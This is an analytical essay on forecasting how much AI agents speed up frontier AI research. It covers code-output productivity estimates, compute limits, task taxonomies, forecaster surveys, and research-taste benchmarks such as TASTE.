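*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that AI research effort is growing at least 25-fold a year, while the number of human researchers grows by about 4%. Such growth has little effect while AI does a tiny share of the work, but that share can rise quickly. If AI supplied 0.1% as much research effort as people, two years of 25-fold growth would raise that to about 60%.

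Forecasters still need to know how much human labor the agents are worth. Agent hours are a poor measure of this. Anthropic's research teams had 19 agent hours for every human hour in August 2026, but that doesn't imply that research had become 20 times as fast. The rapid growth of coding-agent use at OpenAI is also a poor guide, because much of that use may add little to research.

In a July 2026 note for METR, Kwa started from output instead. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time on code and that AI did not help with the other half. In a Cobb-Douglas equation that weights the two halves equally, an eightfold increase in code corresponds to each researcher being about 2.8 (√8) times as productive.

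The result hardly depends on how easily code can replace other work. The table shows three values of σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two.

| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher's total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

Researchers could have produced eight times the code by coding very fast for a small part of the day or moderately fast for most of it. In the first case they gain time for other work, and in the second the extra code can substitute for that work. The two effects happen to be about equally valuable when output rises roughly eightfold.

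The number of lines is a bigger uncertainty, because AI may write longer code for the same purpose. In a METR trial with earlier models, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code when they could use AI. Kwa also thinks AI speeds up low-stakes code more than important code, which alone would reduce his estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. If Anthropic's code is also 1.8 times as long as it used to be, the estimate drops to about 2. Some of the new code may be barely useful, such as an elaborate chart that nobody would have made by hand. Kwa's final estimate is about 2.5, though others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

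Anthropic's estimates of how much AI speeds up its work differ widely. In spring 2026, its staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive, up from 1.25 times about seven months earlier. But the earlier figure came from heavy users of its coding tool. People can also badly misjudge their own speed. In METR's 2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that the acceleration of its overall progress was "well short of" a sustained doubling.

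Anthropic's statement is compatible with Kwa's estimate because research also needs compute. Ryan Greenblatt suggests raising the researchers' speed-up to the power 0.55 to get the effect on research as a whole. A researcher speed-up of 2.8 then makes progress 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace of progress would require a researcher speed-up of 3.5. Kwa's forecasting model has a middle value of 0.225 for labor's exponent, and with that value the same 2.8 speed-up would make progress only 1.26 times as fast.

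Making every researcher 2.8 times as fast is worth more than hiring 2.8 times as many people, because the extra people would get in each other's way. If λ is 0.6, a company would need 5.7 times as many researchers for the same effect. A headcount from Anthropic's IPO filing could therefore understate its research labor several-fold. Combined with the figure of 19 agent hours per human hour, this would make an hour of agent work worth about a quarter of a human hour, although the two figures come from different months.

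A list of research tasks could show where agents help. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho, breaks the work of a frontier company into more than sixty tasks, such as watching a training run for problems. It rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI needs little or no human involvement. Denain, Kwon and Ho suggest using the list alongside time horizons, which miss many research tasks, and think an improved version could give forecasters a trend to extrapolate. But forecasters would need to weight the tasks. If AI did 54 of 60 tasks and the other six had taken up half of researchers' time, 90% of the tasks would be automated, but research would be at most twice as fast.

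Forecasters also disagree about how much progress would speed up once AI could do research well. In August 2025, METR reported the results of a pilot survey it ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight AI forecasting experts and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median estimate was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%.

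When told to assume that AI would outperform people on month-long research projects, the superforecasters raised their median to 18%. The experts' median barely changed, to 20.5%. The experts may already have expected AI to do this well, or thought that something else would limit progress. But they put the chance above 50% if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers. With so few participants, a couple of different answers could have changed any of these medians.

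### Tests of research taste

If agents can write code but cannot tell which experiments are worth running, scarce compute limits how much they speed up research. Two recent tests of how well agents judge which experiments are worth running gave very different results for the same model.

P-Zero Research tested research taste using tasks whose answers can be checked. The AI Futures Project describes preliminary results in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matched "expert humans". Because of these results, Lifland raised the forecasting model's assumed rate of improvement in AI taste by about a tenth. He also raised the ratio between the best and the median human researcher from 3.7 to 4.

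In *TASTE*, by contrast, Baig and colleagues found that Opus 5 performed close to chance when judging AI safety proposals. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers' preferences on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. The margin of error is about ten percentage points, so even Fable 5 may have done little better than chance.

The tests measure different kinds of judgement. A researcher on *TASTE* distinguishes taste in easy-to-verify work from taste in hard-to-verify work, and expects developers to improve models on the easy kind by default. A model can practise predicting whether a change will reduce training costs, because an experiment gives the answer, but it can't practise in the same way when judging whether a safety proposal addresses the right problem.

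The checkable tasks are the closer comparison for forecasts of software efficiency. But a model that is good at predicting the results of small experiments may still be poor at choosing a research direction that produces results only after months of work or at very large scale. Those choices may matter most if a few large ideas account for much of the progress.

### Whether copies add diversity

Copies of one model add to the number of researchers more than to the variety of their judgments. Suppose 101 copies vote on which of two proposals is better, and each is right 60% of the time. If they make mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority will be right 60% of the time, however many copies vote.

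*TASTE* contains some evidence that models make the same mistakes. When two proposals responded to the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each answered it. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the proposals responded to different questions. If those 74 were among the 92, it was right on only about four of the other 18, which is worse than guessing. More copies of the same model would probably repeat that error.

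A company can make copies behave differently by giving them different information. Baig and colleagues, for example, used a single model to write all the proposals in their study and gave it different paper summaries to get a wider range of ideas. A company could also mix models from different developers or let its human researchers choose the directions. Similarity between copies matters less for work with a clear test, such as fixing a program, because the copies can divide up the tasks and the test will catch many of their mistakes.

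Forecasters could account for the remaining similarity between copies by applying a larger parallelization penalty to them than to people, but they would have to guess how much larger. Trammell's proposed experiment with growing groups of agents could provide an estimate if researchers ran it once with copies of a single model and once with a mixture of equally capable models.
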